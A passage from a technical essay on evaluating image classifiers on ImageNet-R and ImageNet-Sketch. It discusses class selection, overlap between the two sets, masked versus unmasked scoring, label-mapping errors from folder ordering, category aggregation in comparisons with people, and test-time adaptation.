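The choices that make the labels cleaner also make the test narrower. A high score on ImageNet-R shows that a classifier recognises popular subjects, but not how well it would recognise a drawing of a radiator or a soap dispenser. The missing classes tend to be things people rarely draw, possibly because they are hard to draw recognisably. If so, the missing classes are harder than the ones in the set.

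The list may also favour models trained on web images. A subject with many renditions on Flickr probably has many on other sites too, so such a model is more likely to have seen a cartoon strawberry than a cartoon radiator. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on Instagram images cut one network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. They also trained ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet collection, which has about ten times as many labelled images as ImageNet-1k but excludes renditions. This cut its error only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

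The choice of classes can't fully explain such gains. ImageNet-Sketch covers every ImageNet-1k class, including radiators, and the large CLIP model, which was trained on web images, classifies more than twice as many of its sketches correctly as ResNet-50 does. But the advantage may not be as large for subjects that people seldom draw as it is on ImageNet-R.

Within each class, ImageNet-R includes only images that crowd workers selected. They would not have selected a painting so abstract that they couldn't see the lighthouse in it. This kind of selection made Recht and colleagues' new photographs much easier to classify, and Hendrycks and colleagues cited the effect in 2019 as a reason to build a harder test. Nobody has measured its size for ImageNet-R, where it would depend on how many workers had to select an image.

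Some selection of this kind is unavoidable, because an image that nobody can recognise has no reliable label. But it means that ImageNet-R barely tests classifiers on ambiguous pictures, such as a half-finished sketch that some people take for a dog and others for a wolf. A classifier that matched human accuracy on ImageNet-R could still be much worse than people at interpreting such pictures.

Removing images with several objects also makes the test easier. Many of ImageNet's validation photographs show objects from more than one class, and a classifier can be marked wrong for naming an object other than the labelled one. That should happen less often on ImageNet-R, so the large drop in accuracy from photographs to renditions occurs despite selection that somewhat favours the renditions.

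### Drawings that appear in both test sets

Papers often report ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch side by side, and a gain on both looks like two separate confirmations. Because of the shared drawings, it is less than that. Let w be the share of ImageNet-R's images that come from ImageNet-Sketch. Then

accuracy on ImageNet-R = w × accuracy on the shared drawings + (1 − w) × accuracy on the rest

where w is at most about one third. Suppose a new training method improves accuracy by six points on black-and-white sketches and does nothing for paintings, toys or tattoos. Its score on ImageNet-Sketch rises by six points, and its score on ImageNet-R can rise by up to two. Two points are well beyond what chance in the choice of images would produce, so the method would seem to help with renditions in general when it only helps with sketches.

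The shared drawings make up at most a fifth of ImageNet-Sketch, a smaller share than in ImageNet-R, where at least two thirds of the images are not in ImageNet-Sketch. The shared drawings alone could account for a gain of six points on both sets only if the method improved on those drawings by at least 30 points.

The overlap is a bigger problem when researchers train on one set and test on the other. *Robust Visual Representation Learning with Multi-modal Prior Knowledge for Image Classification* describes training on the ImageNet-Sketch drawings of 100 classes and testing on several sets, including the matching classes of ImageNet-R. Unless the researchers first removed the shared drawings, their model was trained on some of the test images and their correct labels.

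For Split ImageNet-R, *DualPrompt* divides the 30,000 images into 24,000 for training and 6,000 for testing. If ImageNet-R does still contain rotated copies of some drawings, a drawing could be in the training set and its copy in the test set.

The simplest way to get two independent results is to score ImageNet-Sketch only on the 800 classes, including radiators, that ImageNet-R leaves out. Those classes contributed no drawings to ImageNet-R.

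## Scoring a 1,000-way classifier on 200 classes

A classifier trained on ImageNet-1k has 1,000 outputs, but the right answer on ImageNet-R is always one of 200 classes. The classifier's highest logit can therefore belong to one of the other 800. For example, it might label a picture of a plush panda "teddy bear", which is not an ImageNet-R class, although "panda" is. The scorer can count that answer as a mistake, or ignore the 800 outside classes and use the highest logit among the 200. The second method, called masking, is the usual practice on ImageNet-R.

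### The procedure

Write S for the class subset, here the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, and f_k(x) for the logit that the classifier gives class k on image x. Masked scoring then has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on x and take all 1,000 logits.
2. Keep the 200 logits of the classes in S and discard the other 800.
3. Answer with the class that has the highest remaining logit.
4. Count the image as correct if that class is its label.

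Unmasked scoring skips step 2. The network is the same in both cases, and nobody retrains it.

In code, step 2 normally uses a list of 200 positions or a row of 1,000 true-or-false values. Setting the 800 unwanted logits to minus infinity has the same effect, but setting them to zero can produce wrong predictions. Logits can be negative, so an outside class at zero would outrank a correct class at −0.5. Errors can also come from misidentifying which 200 of the 1,000 positions belong to S.

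Here is the plush panda with an imaginary classifier that has only five classes.

| Class | In S? | Logit | Probability, all classes | Probability, S only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear | no | 3.0 | 63.6% | – |
| Panda | yes | 2.0 | 23.4% | 84.4% |
| Pillow | no | 1.0 | 8.6% | – |
| Pig | yes | 0.0 | 3.2% | 11.4% |
| Lighthouse | yes | −1.0 | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Without the mask the answer is "teddy bear", which is wrong. With it, the answer is "panda".

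### Who states the rule

The README of ImageNet-R's official code repository, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *ImageNet-R(endition) and DeepAugment (ICCV 2021)*, gives the number of classes and images and a download link, but no instructions for scoring a model with 1,000 outputs.

Later papers state the rule more explicitly. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP models they had fine-tuned on ImageNet. When a test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, they predict the most probable of those classes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models and limited predictions to the 200 classes, both on ImageNet-R and on the ordinary validation photographs of the same classes. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) applies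 the rule to ImageNet-A, which also has 200 classes, and credits Hendrycks and colleagues with the practice of comparing models within such a subset.

The software that distributes ImageNet-R makes the mask easy to forget. TensorFlow supplies each image with an ImageNet label between 0 and 999, and Apple's *Source code for data.datasets.classification.imagenet_r* (2023) converts the 200 class numbers to the same numbering. The labels then match a classifier's outputs directly, but the other 800 classes are not masked. Anyone who then takes the highest logit gets an unmasked score. No error message appears, and the score looks plausible, but it is too low to compare fairly with masked scores.

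### Masking can't lower a score

Take any image x whose label y is in S, and suppose that the unmasked answer is right. Then y has the highest of all 1,000 logits:

f_y(x) > f_k(x) for every class k other than y

The other 199 classes in S are among those k, so y also has the highest logit within S, and the masked answer is right too. Every image that is correct without the mask is therefore correct with it, and

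masked accuracy ≥ unmasked accuracy

The gain comes from images that are correct only with the mask. On such an image, y leads within S but not overall, so the overall leader must be outside S. The reverse also holds: if the overall leader is outside S and y leads within S, masking turns a wrong answer into a right one. The gain is therefore exactly the share of images for which both are true. (The proof ignores ties between logits, but it still works if the program breaks them in the same fixed order both times.)

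It helps to split the gain into two factors. Let o be the share of images whose overall top class is outside S, and let r be the share of those images on which the true class leads within S. Then

gain = o × r

A classifier that guesses at random picks a class outside S on 80% of images. On one in 200 of those images, the true class has the highest score in S, so the mask raises accuracy by 0.8 × 0.005, or 0.4 percentage points. This matches the difference between chance accuracy without the mask (one in 1,000, or 0.1%) and with it (one in 200, or 0.5%).

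Masking never lowers a model's accuracy, so a reader can sometimes compare scores that follow different rules. If model A gets 45% without a mask and model B gets 40% with one, then A's masked accuracy is at least 45%, and A is ahead on masked scoring. If A's 45% is the masked score and B's 40% is unmasked, a reader can't tell which model is better under either rule.

The change in chance level matters mostly for very low scores. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports an attempt to adapt ResNet-50 to ImageNet-A that raised its accuracy from 0% to 0.13%, and describes this as a return to chance, given as 0.1%. That accuracy is about ten correct answers on 7,500 images, which is close to the seven or eight expected from guessing among 1,000 classes but well below the roughly 37 expected from guessing among 200.

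### Two models can change places

Masking raises different models' scores by different amounts, so it can change their order. Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 renditions, with these results:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the mask | 400 | 430 |
| Top class outside S, true class leads within S | 150 | 60 |
| Top class outside S, true class doesn't lead within S | 100 | 40 |
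| Top class in S but wrong | 350 | 470 |
| **Unmasked accuracy** | 40% | 43% |
| **Masked accuracy** | 55% | 49% |

Model B leads Model A by three points without the mask and trails it by six with the mask. Masking corrects the predictions on 90 more images for A than for B, which exceeds B's original lead of 30 images.

Both rankings are calculated correctly. Model A often predicts a class outside the 200, and when it does, the right answer is usually the class it scores highest among the 200. Model B mostly predicts classes within the 200 but confuses them with one another. Model A is therefore the better choice for sorting pictures into those 200 classes, and Model B is better for picking the right name out of 1,000.

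It's impossible to tell from masked scores alone whether models would rank in the same order without masking. Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet-R results include three versions of a small CLIP model that score within 0.9 points of each other: plain zero-shot CLIP at 69.3%, their own best version at 69.7%, and WiSE-FT, which averages the network's weights from before and after further training on ImageNet, at 70.2%. If masking raised WiSE-FT's score by one point more than the zero-shot model's, the zero-shot model would be slightly ahead without masking.

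Xiao and colleagues also average each model's accuracy over five test sets. The model chooses among 1,000 classes on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2, 200 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and 113 on ObjectNet. Masking the excluded classes therefore affects three of the five scores.

### Which models should gain most

Masking can't raise a model's accuracy by more than its unmasked error, so a model that is right on 95% of images gains at most five points. Random guessing gains only 0.4 points. The large gains should go to models in between, which detect something about the picture but give the highest score to a class outside the 200.

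Models that respond to the medium rather than the subject are one group of likely candidates. ImageNet has classes for some media, such as "comic book" and "jigsaw puzzle", and for objects such as "teddy bear" and "piggy bank", but none of these four is in ImageNet-R. A model that answers "comic book" for a cartoon lighthouse gains from masking if "lighthouse" is its best guess among the 200 classes. But if it has barely detected the lighthouse, removing "comic book" may just promote another wrong class.

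Masking should also help models that confuse similar classes when the wrong class is outside S. If a model labels a Yorkshire terrier as a silky terrier, its prediction is wrong without the mask and probably right with it, because ImageNet-R leaves out the silky terrier. The same applies when a model labels a tabby as a "tiger cat", which ImageNet-R also leaves out. Masking doesn't help a model that confuses the toy poodle with the standard poodle, since both are in S.

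It's harder to say whether ResNet-50 or CLIP should gain more. ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet's labels that a stuffed toy is a "teddy bear", whereas CLIP learned from web captions, and a caption for a plush panda probably includes the word "panda". That would make ResNet-50 gain more, and the published gap between the two would be too small. But zero-shot CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels, so it may confuse neighbouring classes such as "tabby" and "tiger cat" more often, which would make CLIP gain more.

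Xiao and colleagues' results are weak evidence of the second effect. Zero-shot CLIP trails WiSE-FT by 4.8 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which needs no mask, and by 0.9 on ImageNet-R. But the two datasets also contain different kinds of pictures, which could explain the whole difference.

Restricting predictions to the 200 classes does not raise the accuracy of a model that already predicts only those classes, such as a network with 200 outputs or a text-based model given only the 200 class names.

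### The effect on confidence

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it makes no difference to accuracy whether the mask comes before or after it. It does make a difference to the probabilities. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* restricts the logits first and then applies softmax, so that the probabilities of the remaining classes add up to 100%. For any class c in S, this gives

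masked probability of c = p(c) / P(S)

where p(c) is its ordinary probability and P(S) is the total ordinary probability of all the classes in S. P(S) is less than one, so every class in S becomes more probable. In the example of the plush panda, P(S) is 27.7%, and the probability of "panda" rises from 23.4% to 84.4%. The picture and the network haven't changed. The classifier merely appears surer because its favourite answer is no longer available.

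Someone could also apply softmax to all 1,000 logits, pick the best class in S and report its original probability. The answer would still be "panda", but with a confidence of 23.4%. Two papers can therefore report the same accuracy on ImageNet-R but very different calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Masking also lowers cross-entropy, a common measure of error equal to −log of the probability of the true class. Renormalising over S reduces it by −log P(S) on every image. For the panda, using natural logarithms, it falls from 1.45 to 0.17. Accuracy changes only when the most probable of the 1,000 classes is outside S, but cross-entropy falls even on images the classifier already had right.

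### What experiments have measured

No one appears to have published both masked and unmasked ImageNet-R scores for the same models, so it is unknown how much masking changes the scores or whether it changes the ranking of any real models. This gap is odd, because both scores come from the same logits and the second takes almost no extra computation.

The closest measurement is on ordinary ImageNet photographs. *SpecDrop* (2026) introduces a method that uses an image's broad category to route it through a network made of modules. To check whether the benefit came from the routing or just from knowing the category, the researchers gave other networks the same information as a mask, which kept only the logits of ImageNet classes in the image's true broad category. The figures below are averages over three training runs, except for SpecDrop's unmasked accuracy, which comes from subtracting its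 reported gain.

| Network | Unmasked | Masked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison network without routing | 73.36% | 81.44% | 8.08 |
| SpecDrop | 79.89% | 80.95% | 1.06 |

SpecDrop leads by 6.5 points without the mask but trails by half a point with it, so the mask can reverse the ranking of real networks, as it does for models A and B. An ordinary network without modules gained 7.28 points in one run, from 76.23% to about 83.5%, putting it ahead of both.

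This is a special case, however, because SpecDrop receives the true category even without a mask, so masking adds little information. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, masking changed its accuracy by 0.00 points. SpecDrop also remained more accurate there than the masked comparison network, at 79.23% against 78.47%.

The size of the gain doesn't carry over to ImageNet-R either, where it could be larger or smaller than eight points. *SpecDrop* uses a different mask for each image and keeps the most similar classes. ImageNet-R uses the same mask for every image, which keeps 200 classes of very different kinds and removes many look-alikes. Given a picture of a dog, the classifier can still answer "pizza" or "lighthouse", but it has 30 wrong breeds to choose from instead of 119. On ImageNet-R too, knowing which answers are possible can raise accuracy by more than the difference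 between two methods.

Comparing scores from separate papers can't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because different trained copies of the same network can also score differently. That alone could explain why ResNet-50 gets 2.2% on ImageNet-A in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests and 0% in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, whichever rule each paper used.

### For and against the mask

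One reason to mask the 800 classes that ImageNet-R leaves out is that the workers and students who checked its pictures did not compare each one with those classes. Many people would accept "teddy bear" for a plush panda, and a ceramic pig with a slot in its back is both a pig and a piggy bank. Counting such answers as mistakes would penalise models for using labels that the test was not meant to cover.

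Choosing classes that are hard to confuse works only if the scorer also limits answers to those classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* puts errors from class overlap and ambiguous labels at up to 8.5% on ImageNet but below 0.8% on ImageNet-A. Some of those errors return if a classifier can still answer with a class that the dataset's creators removed from an overlapping pair.

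Masking also makes comparisons with people fairer. Zimmerli and colleagues asked six people to identify partly covered photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and limited the models to the same ten. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 99.90% of the uncovered photographs right, far above its usual accuracy of about 76% with 1,000 classes, partly because the ten classes look very different from one another. When the photographs were heavily covered, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 26.17%, while the people stayed above 93%. If the people had chosen from ten names and ResNet-50 from 1,000, some of that gap would have come from the model's longer list.

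The main objection to the mask is that it gives the model information it wouldn't normally have. A program that describes whatever pictures people upload can't limit its answers in advance to 200 popular subjects. The comparison network in *SpecDrop* gained eight points from similar information without getting any better at recognising images. A masked score is the relevant one for systems that do have a short list, such as a supermarket scale that recognises fruit. But the mask would have to match the system's own list, and no product needs exactly the 200 classes of ImageNet-R.

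The mask can also hide the weakness that ImageNet-R is supposed to expose. A model that labels an embroidered goldfish a "quilt" has responded to the medium, but masking removes that answer before scoring. The model may then be marked correct even if "goldfish" was only a weak second choice.

On balance, masking is a sensible default for comparing models on ImageNet-R, mainly because the labels can't support a strict 1,000-way test. Masked accuracy is a poor guide, though, to how often a model would name a rendition correctly if it weren't restricted to the 200 classes. Unmasked accuracy is too harsh for that purpose because it counts "teddy bear" as wrong for the panda, but it is still useful as the stricter of the two figures. Papers could report both, along with the share of answers outside the 200 classes. Accepting "teddy bear" for the panda and rejecting "manhole cover" would be better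 still, but that would require checking 30,000 pictures against 800 more classes.

### Methods that adapt during the test

Some methods change the network during the test by learning from the unlabeled test images. For these methods, the choice of classes can affect what the network learns as well as how it is scored.

*Tent* (2020) introduces a method that adjusts a network so as to lower the entropy of its predictions:

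H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The sum runs over all the classes c. Entropy is near zero when one class has almost all the probability, and high when many classes share it. Lowering the entropy concentrates the probability, usually on the class that already has the most.

For the plush panda, the mask changes which class scores highest. With all five classes, the entropy is 1.00 (in natural logarithms), and if a program could adjust the logits directly, a small step to lower the entropy would raise "teddy bear" and reduce "panda". With the mask, the entropy is 0.52, and the same kind of step would raise "panda". Tent adjusts parameters that affect every image in a batch, so its effect on any one picture is less direct, but the mask still changes the objective it minimizes.

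The proof that masking can't hurt assumes the same logits with and without the mask. It doesn't apply here, because a network that adapts with the mask ends up with different logits from one that adapts without it. The mask should often help, since it stops the network from becoming more confident about classes that never occur. But it can also push the network towards a wrong class, such as "pig", if that class has the highest logit among the 200.

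The method in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* works with pseudo-labels. The network's own top answer serves as the label for each test image, and the network then trains on it. Many of these labels are wrong, so the researchers replaced the usual cross-entropy with

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability of the pseudo-label and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Larger values reduce the influence of pseudo-labels that the network finds improbable, which are more likely to be wrong. Here too the mask matters, because without it the pseudo-label for the panda is "teddy bear".

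On ImageNet-R, ResNet-50's error fell from 63.8% to 54.1% with pseudo-labels and to 56.1% with entropy minimisation. For EfficientNet-L2, a much larger network trained on 300 million additional images, the error fell from 23.5% to 17.4% with pseudo-labels and to 19.7% with entropy minimisation.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* cites Hendrycks and colleagues for ResNet-50's starting error of 63.8%, so comparing that figure with the adapted network's 54.1% depends on both papers using the same scoring rule. If the 54.1% came from unmasked scoring, masking would lower it or leave it unchanged, and the true improvement would be at least the reported 9.7 points.

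Some adaptation methods also have settings that depend on the number of classes. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Ding, 2025) lets the network learn from an unlabelled image only if its entropy is below 0.4 × ln C, where C is the number of classes. The threshold is 2.76 for 1,000 classes and 2.12 for 200, so masking can change which images the network learns from. An image with an entropy of 2.4 would qualify under the first threshold but not the second, unless masking also lowered its entropy below 2.12.

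The table shows some of Wang and Ding's results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R. ETA is an earlier method that uses the same threshold. Their own method also relies on a person to give the correct label for a few test images, which it selects from each batch of 64.

| Method | True labels per 64 images | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 63.8% |
| Tent | 0 | 57.8% |
| ETA | 0 | 54.0% |
| Wang and Ding | 1 | 51.5% |
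| Wang and Ding | 3 | 49.7% |

Wang and Ding's error without adaptation almost equals the 63.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues report for ResNet-50. It would very probably have been higher without a mask, so Wang and Ding most likely masked the outputs for scoring. This doesn't show whether they also masked them during adaptation. Their method uses about 470 test-set labels with one label per batch and about 1,400 with three, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of Tent or ETA.

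To keep the list of 200 classes from influencing the network, researchers can adapt the network over all 1,000 classes and apply the mask only for scoring. Adapting with the mask is also legitimate, but it measures how well a network can adjust when the possible classes are given in advance. Papers on adaptation should therefore state which classes were used for adaptation and which for scoring.

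### Models trained on ImageNet-R

In continual learning, "ImageNet-R accuracy" means something different. Since *DualPrompt* introduced Split ImageNet-R in 2022, researchers in that field have trained models on most of the renditions and tested them on the rest. These models have already learned from labelled cartoons, toys and tattoos of the classes in the test, so their scores are weak evidence of whether a classifier trained on photographs can recognise renditions. The list of possible answers also differs, because it grows with each new batch of classes and reaches 200 only at the end, when there are no outside classes to mask. A continual-learning score of 75% therefore doesn't indicate the same ability as a masked score of 75% for an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

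## Label mapping: folder order and broad categories

To mark an answer right or wrong, a program needs a label mapping, the rule that links the classifier's outputs to labels. For ImageNet-R, the mapping can be as simple as a table of 200 numbers, but the score is meaningless without it.

### Two numbers for one class

An ImageNet classifier's outputs are numbered from 0 to 999 and carry no class names. The numbers follow the sorted order of the classes' WordNet IDs, so in Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k*, tench (a freshwater fish) is 0, goldfish is 1 and great white shark is 2.

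ImageNet-R comes as 200 folders named by WordNet ID. ImageFolder, the standard loader in the machine-learning library PyTorch, sorts the folders it finds by name and numbers them from 0. ImageNet-R has no folder for tench, which is class 0 in ImageNet, so every later class gets a lower number than it has in ImageNet.

| Class | Classifier output | ImageNet-R folder number | Answer that the folder number would accept |
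|---|---|---|---|
| Tench | 0 | none | – |
| Goldfish | 1 | 0 | Tench |
| Great white shark | 2 | 1 | Goldfish |

If the program compares the two numbers directly, a drawing of a goldfish counts as correct only when the classifier answers "tench". In general,

folder number = output number − number of missing classes earlier in the list

ImageNet-R omits the tench, the first class in ImageNet's list, so each of its classes has a folder number at least 1 lower than its ImageNet index. A perfect classifier would therefore score 0% if its outputs were compared directly with the folder numbers. To be marked correct on a drawing of a lighthouse, a classifier would have to label it as one particular animal, because the folder numbers stop at 199 and the first 398 outputs are all animals.

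One fix, used in Apple's code, is to look up each folder's WordNet ID and use its position in the full list of 1,000 classes as the label. The other is to keep the folder numbers and cut the classifier's outputs to the same 200 classes in the same order, which also prevents it from predicting the other 800. Applying both fixes brings the error back. So does cutting the outputs to 200 for TensorFlow's copy of ImageNet-R, because its labels already use the 1,000-class numbering.

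ImageNet-Sketch avoids the problem as long as all 1,000 folders are there, because the folder numbers then equal the output numbers.

### Scores near zero

The same mistake happens with ordinary photographs. In a PyTorch forum thread, *ImageFolder dataLoader for ImageNet with selected classes and pretrained PyTorch model*, a user tested a pretrained network on some of ImageNet's validation folders and found it was hardly ever right. The reply explains that ImageFolder had renumbered the remaining folders. The reply's sample code replaces the numbers with class names but still numbers its two example classes 0 and 1, so it would need changes to restore the original numbering.

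A user of timm, a library of pretrained image models, had similar trouble with ImageNet-A. A small DeiT model scored 0.16% instead of the 7.213% in timm's published table, which is 12 correct answers out of 7,500 instead of 541. A version of ResNet-50 scored 0.08%, or six correct answers, which is no better than guessing. The likely cause is folder numbering, since the user had unzipped the 200 folders unchanged and the command specified only the folder and the model, with no list of classes. If so, all 12 "correct" answers were wrong, because ImageNet-A has no tench either.

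The ResNet-50 result alone might not have looked suspicious, because an ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 2% or less on ImageNet-A. It scores 36% on ImageNet-R, so a result of 0.1% there would be an obvious sign of a fault.

ImageNet's files can also cause a mismatch, because the contest used a different order. The list on ImageNet's *browse synsets* page starts with the kit fox, the English setter and the Australian terrier. In the fast.ai forum thread *Validating pretrained models (available in torchvision) on Imagenet validation set*, a user sorted the validation photographs into folders named with the contest's numbers. The user checked many folders and found the right kind of object in each, but the labels didn't match the network's outputs until the user renamed the folders with WordNet IDs.

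ImageFolder sorts folder names as text, so all 112 names that start with 1, including "10", "100" and "1000", come before "2". Folder "2", the English setter, therefore gets the number 112, which is the classifier's output for "conch". Looking at the pictures can't reveal the error, because every picture is in the right folder.

### Errors that look like results

A label mapping that is wrong for only some classes is more dangerous than one that is wrong for every class, because the score can still look reasonable. When every class is wrong, the score is obviously too low, at least on ImageNet-R.

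Suppose someone's copy of ImageNet-Sketch lacks the folder for "hook", which is output 600. The 600 classes before it keep their correct numbers, and the 399 after it get a number that is one too low. If ResNet-50 does equally well on both groups and rarely earns credit by accident, its score falls from 22.9% to

22.9% × 600/999 ≈ 13.8%

That is close to AlexNet's 12.0% in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so a reader might conclude that ResNet-50 is barely better on sketches. If a paper scores all its models with the same faulty code, each loses about the same proportion of its accuracy. Their ranking will mostly stay the same, but a five-point gap shrinks to three, and the scores can't be meaningfully compared with those in other papers.

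Cleaning a test set can remove whole classes. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed images of the wrong domain from several test sets, and their cleaned ImageNet-Sketch has 991 classes. Anyone who loads it from 991 folders needs to map the folder indices to ImageNet's class indices, which the original set didn't require.

Smaller errors are even harder to notice. If a table for ImageNet-R swaps two of the 200 classes, about 300 of the 30,000 images get the wrong label. This lowers the measured accuracy of ResNet-50 by roughly 0.4 points and that of a model with 70% accuracy by about 0.7, which is comparable to the gaps between the three CLIP models that Xiao and colleagues tested.

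A good check is to run ordinary validation photographs of the same classes through the same code and look at the accuracy for each class, because the average may not show a wrong label number. A class that scores 0% on clear photographs probably has one.

### People and models with 16 answers

Sometimes the labels are broader than the classifier's outputs, so several outputs map to one label. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) uses such a mapping to compare classifiers with people. People can't reasonably choose among 1,000 classes, and most don't know the names of a hundred dog breeds, so the study uses 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and airplane, which cover 227 of ImageNet's classes.

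The study tested people and models on 17 sets of unusual images, including one of drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Seven people each saw 800 sketches, an average of 50 for each of the 16 categories. Each sketch appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the person then clicked on a category. The short display was meant to limit the brain's feedback processing, which the networks in the study lack. People might do better with more time.

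The 800 sketches are only 1.6% of ImageNet-Sketch. The random choice of sketches can shift the measured accuracy by up to about 3.5 points in either direction, not counting any error from copies or wrong labels.

Geirhos and colleagues found people more robust than the models on five of the 17 sets, including the sketches. Their table gives average accuracies over all 17 sets of 55.9% for ResNet-50, 70.8% for CLIP and 82.9% for Noisy Student, a version of EfficientNet-L2. These averages combine sketches with blurred, rotated and noisy photographs, so they don't show how far ahead people were on sketches. They also can't be compared with ResNet-50's 22.9% on the full ImageNet-Sketch, where the model had 1,000 possible answers instead of 16.

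The researchers also asked whether people and models get the same sketches wrong. Their measure, error consistency, corrects for the agreement that two observers would reach by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of images by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is 0.5.

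On sketches, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.74 with VGG-16, which has a quite different design. Most models made similar errors and formed one cluster, while people formed another. CLIP and a network trained on 940 million images were partial exceptions, with errors closer to those of people.

The mapping could explain some of this clustering. All the ImageNet models' answers go through the same conversion to 16 categories, and people's answers don't, so any bias in the conversion would make the models look more alike. But it can't be the main explanation, because models that share the conversion can still have low consistency with each other. ResNet-50's consistency was only 0.44 with the same network trained on images in painterly styles, and 0.31 with BagNet-9, a network limited to small patches of the image.

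### Adding or averaging probabilities

To convert an ImageNet classifier's output into one of the 16 categories, a program needs a list of the ImageNet classes in each category. These lists can come from WordNet's hierarchy. *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet*, a guide to the robustness software library, shows how to enter a broad category's WordNet ID and get every ImageNet class below it. The library also includes a ready-made version of the 16 categories.

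The same category name can refer to different groups. In the library's 16-category set, "cat" has the WordNet ID for domestic cats. In its ten-category set, "cat" has the ID labeled "feline" elsewhere in the same guide, which includes lions and leopards. A sketch of a lion therefore counts as a cat in the ten-category set but has no category in the 16-category set.

The program then needs a rule for combining the probabilities within each group. Geirhos and colleagues average them. Suppose that, for one sketch, 120 dog classes have a total probability of 0.60 and four bear classes have a total of 0.08, with the rest spread over other classes.

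| Category | Classes | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 120 | 0.60 | 0.005 |
| Bear | 4 | 0.08 | 0.020 |

Adding the probabilities gives "dog", and averaging them gives "bear". The image and the network's output are the same in both cases.

The argument for averaging comes from Bayes' rule. A classifier's probability for a class depends on how well the image fits the class and on how common the class was in training. The 1,000 classes are about equally common in ImageNet's training photographs, so the 120 dog classes together are 30 times as common as the four bear classes. In the 16-category test, dogs and bears are equally common. Let n be the number of classes in a category. If each category has a prior probability of 1/16, shared equally among its classes, then

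probability of the category ∝ (1/n) × sum of its class probabilities

which is the average. Adding is the right rule when the test has as many images of each breed of dog as of each kind of bear. Averaging is right when it has as many dogs as bears, as in this experiment.

The correction is large. If a classifier puts all its probability on dogs and bears, averaging gives "dog" only when dogs have more than 30/31 of it, or 96.8%. This is sound if the probabilities are accurate, but there is less reason to trust them for sketches, which differ from the training photographs. A network that makes a low-confidence prediction for a drawing may spread a little probability over many unrelated classes, and averaging gives that probability more weight in categories with few classes.

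A simpler rule is to report the category of the single highest-scoring class. If one breed has 0.40 of the dogs' 0.60 in the example above, the highest-scoring class is a dog, so this rule gives "dog", while averaging still gives "bear".

Only the highest-class rule guarantees that a correct answer among the 1,000 classes stays correct among the 16. If the sketch does show that breed, averaging turns a right answer into a wrong one. Adding can also do this. For example, if "brown bear" is the highest class at 0.07 and the dog breeds share 0.60 evenly, a correct "brown bear" becomes "dog". Broad categories usually make a test easier because confusing two breeds no longer counts as an error, but unlike masking, they can lower a score when probabilities are averaged or added.

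Geirhos and colleagues decided against retraining the network's last layer to give 16 outputs because the result would depend on choices such as the training images and settings, and because the last layer can be a large part of the model. In ShuffleNet, a small network, it holds more than half of the parameters. Averaging leaves the network unchanged and suits a test with equally common categories. But the size of any gap between people and models depends on the choice to average, so it would be useful to also report the result from using the highest class in each category.

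### ImageNet-D: keeping only the classes that match

Some labels in a test set from outside ImageNet may match no ImageNet class. DomainNet, for example, has about 596,000 images in 345 classes and six styles: photographs, clip art, paintings, sketches, infographics and quick doodles. Its classes include "The Great Wall of China" and "paper clip", which an ImageNet classifier can't output.

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues made ImageNet-D (2022) by keeping only the DomainNet classes that map onto ImageNet's. This lets researchers test an ImageNet classifier on DomainNet's paintings and sketches without training a new output layer. Some DomainNet classes, such as "dog", are broader than ImageNet's, so researchers again have to choose whether to add the scores of the matching ImageNet classes, average them or take the highest.

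The smaller class list also changes what a score measures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested ImageNet models on ImageNet-D but CLIP models on all the DomainNet classes, and they warn that the two sets of results aren't comparable. The CLIP models classified different images and chose from a different list of classes.

This could reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical example, half of DomainNet's images belong to classes in ImageNet-D. A CLIP model gets 60% of those right and 40% of the others, so it scores 50% on DomainNet. An ImageNet model scores 55% on ImageNet-D. The published scores would put the ImageNet model five points ahead, although CLIP is five points ahead on the images both models classified.

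The mismatch also affects effective robustness, which is accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. The prediction comes from a line fitted to the ImageNet models. If those models were scored on ImageNet-D and CLIP on all of DomainNet, CLIP's distance from the line partly reflects the difference in classes. Comparisons among Mayilvahanan and colleagues' own CLIP models avoid this problem, because those models all classified the same images into the same 345 classes.

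## 2020 to 2021: Which photograph accuracy to compare with

ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of ImageNet-R. To tell how much of that error comes from the renditions, readers need its error rate on photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues report an error rate of 23.9% on the full ImageNet validation set, where the network has 1,000 possible answers, and 7.9% on ImageNet-200, which consists of the validation photographs of ImageNet-R's 200 classes.

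| Photographs used as the baseline | Error on photographs | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
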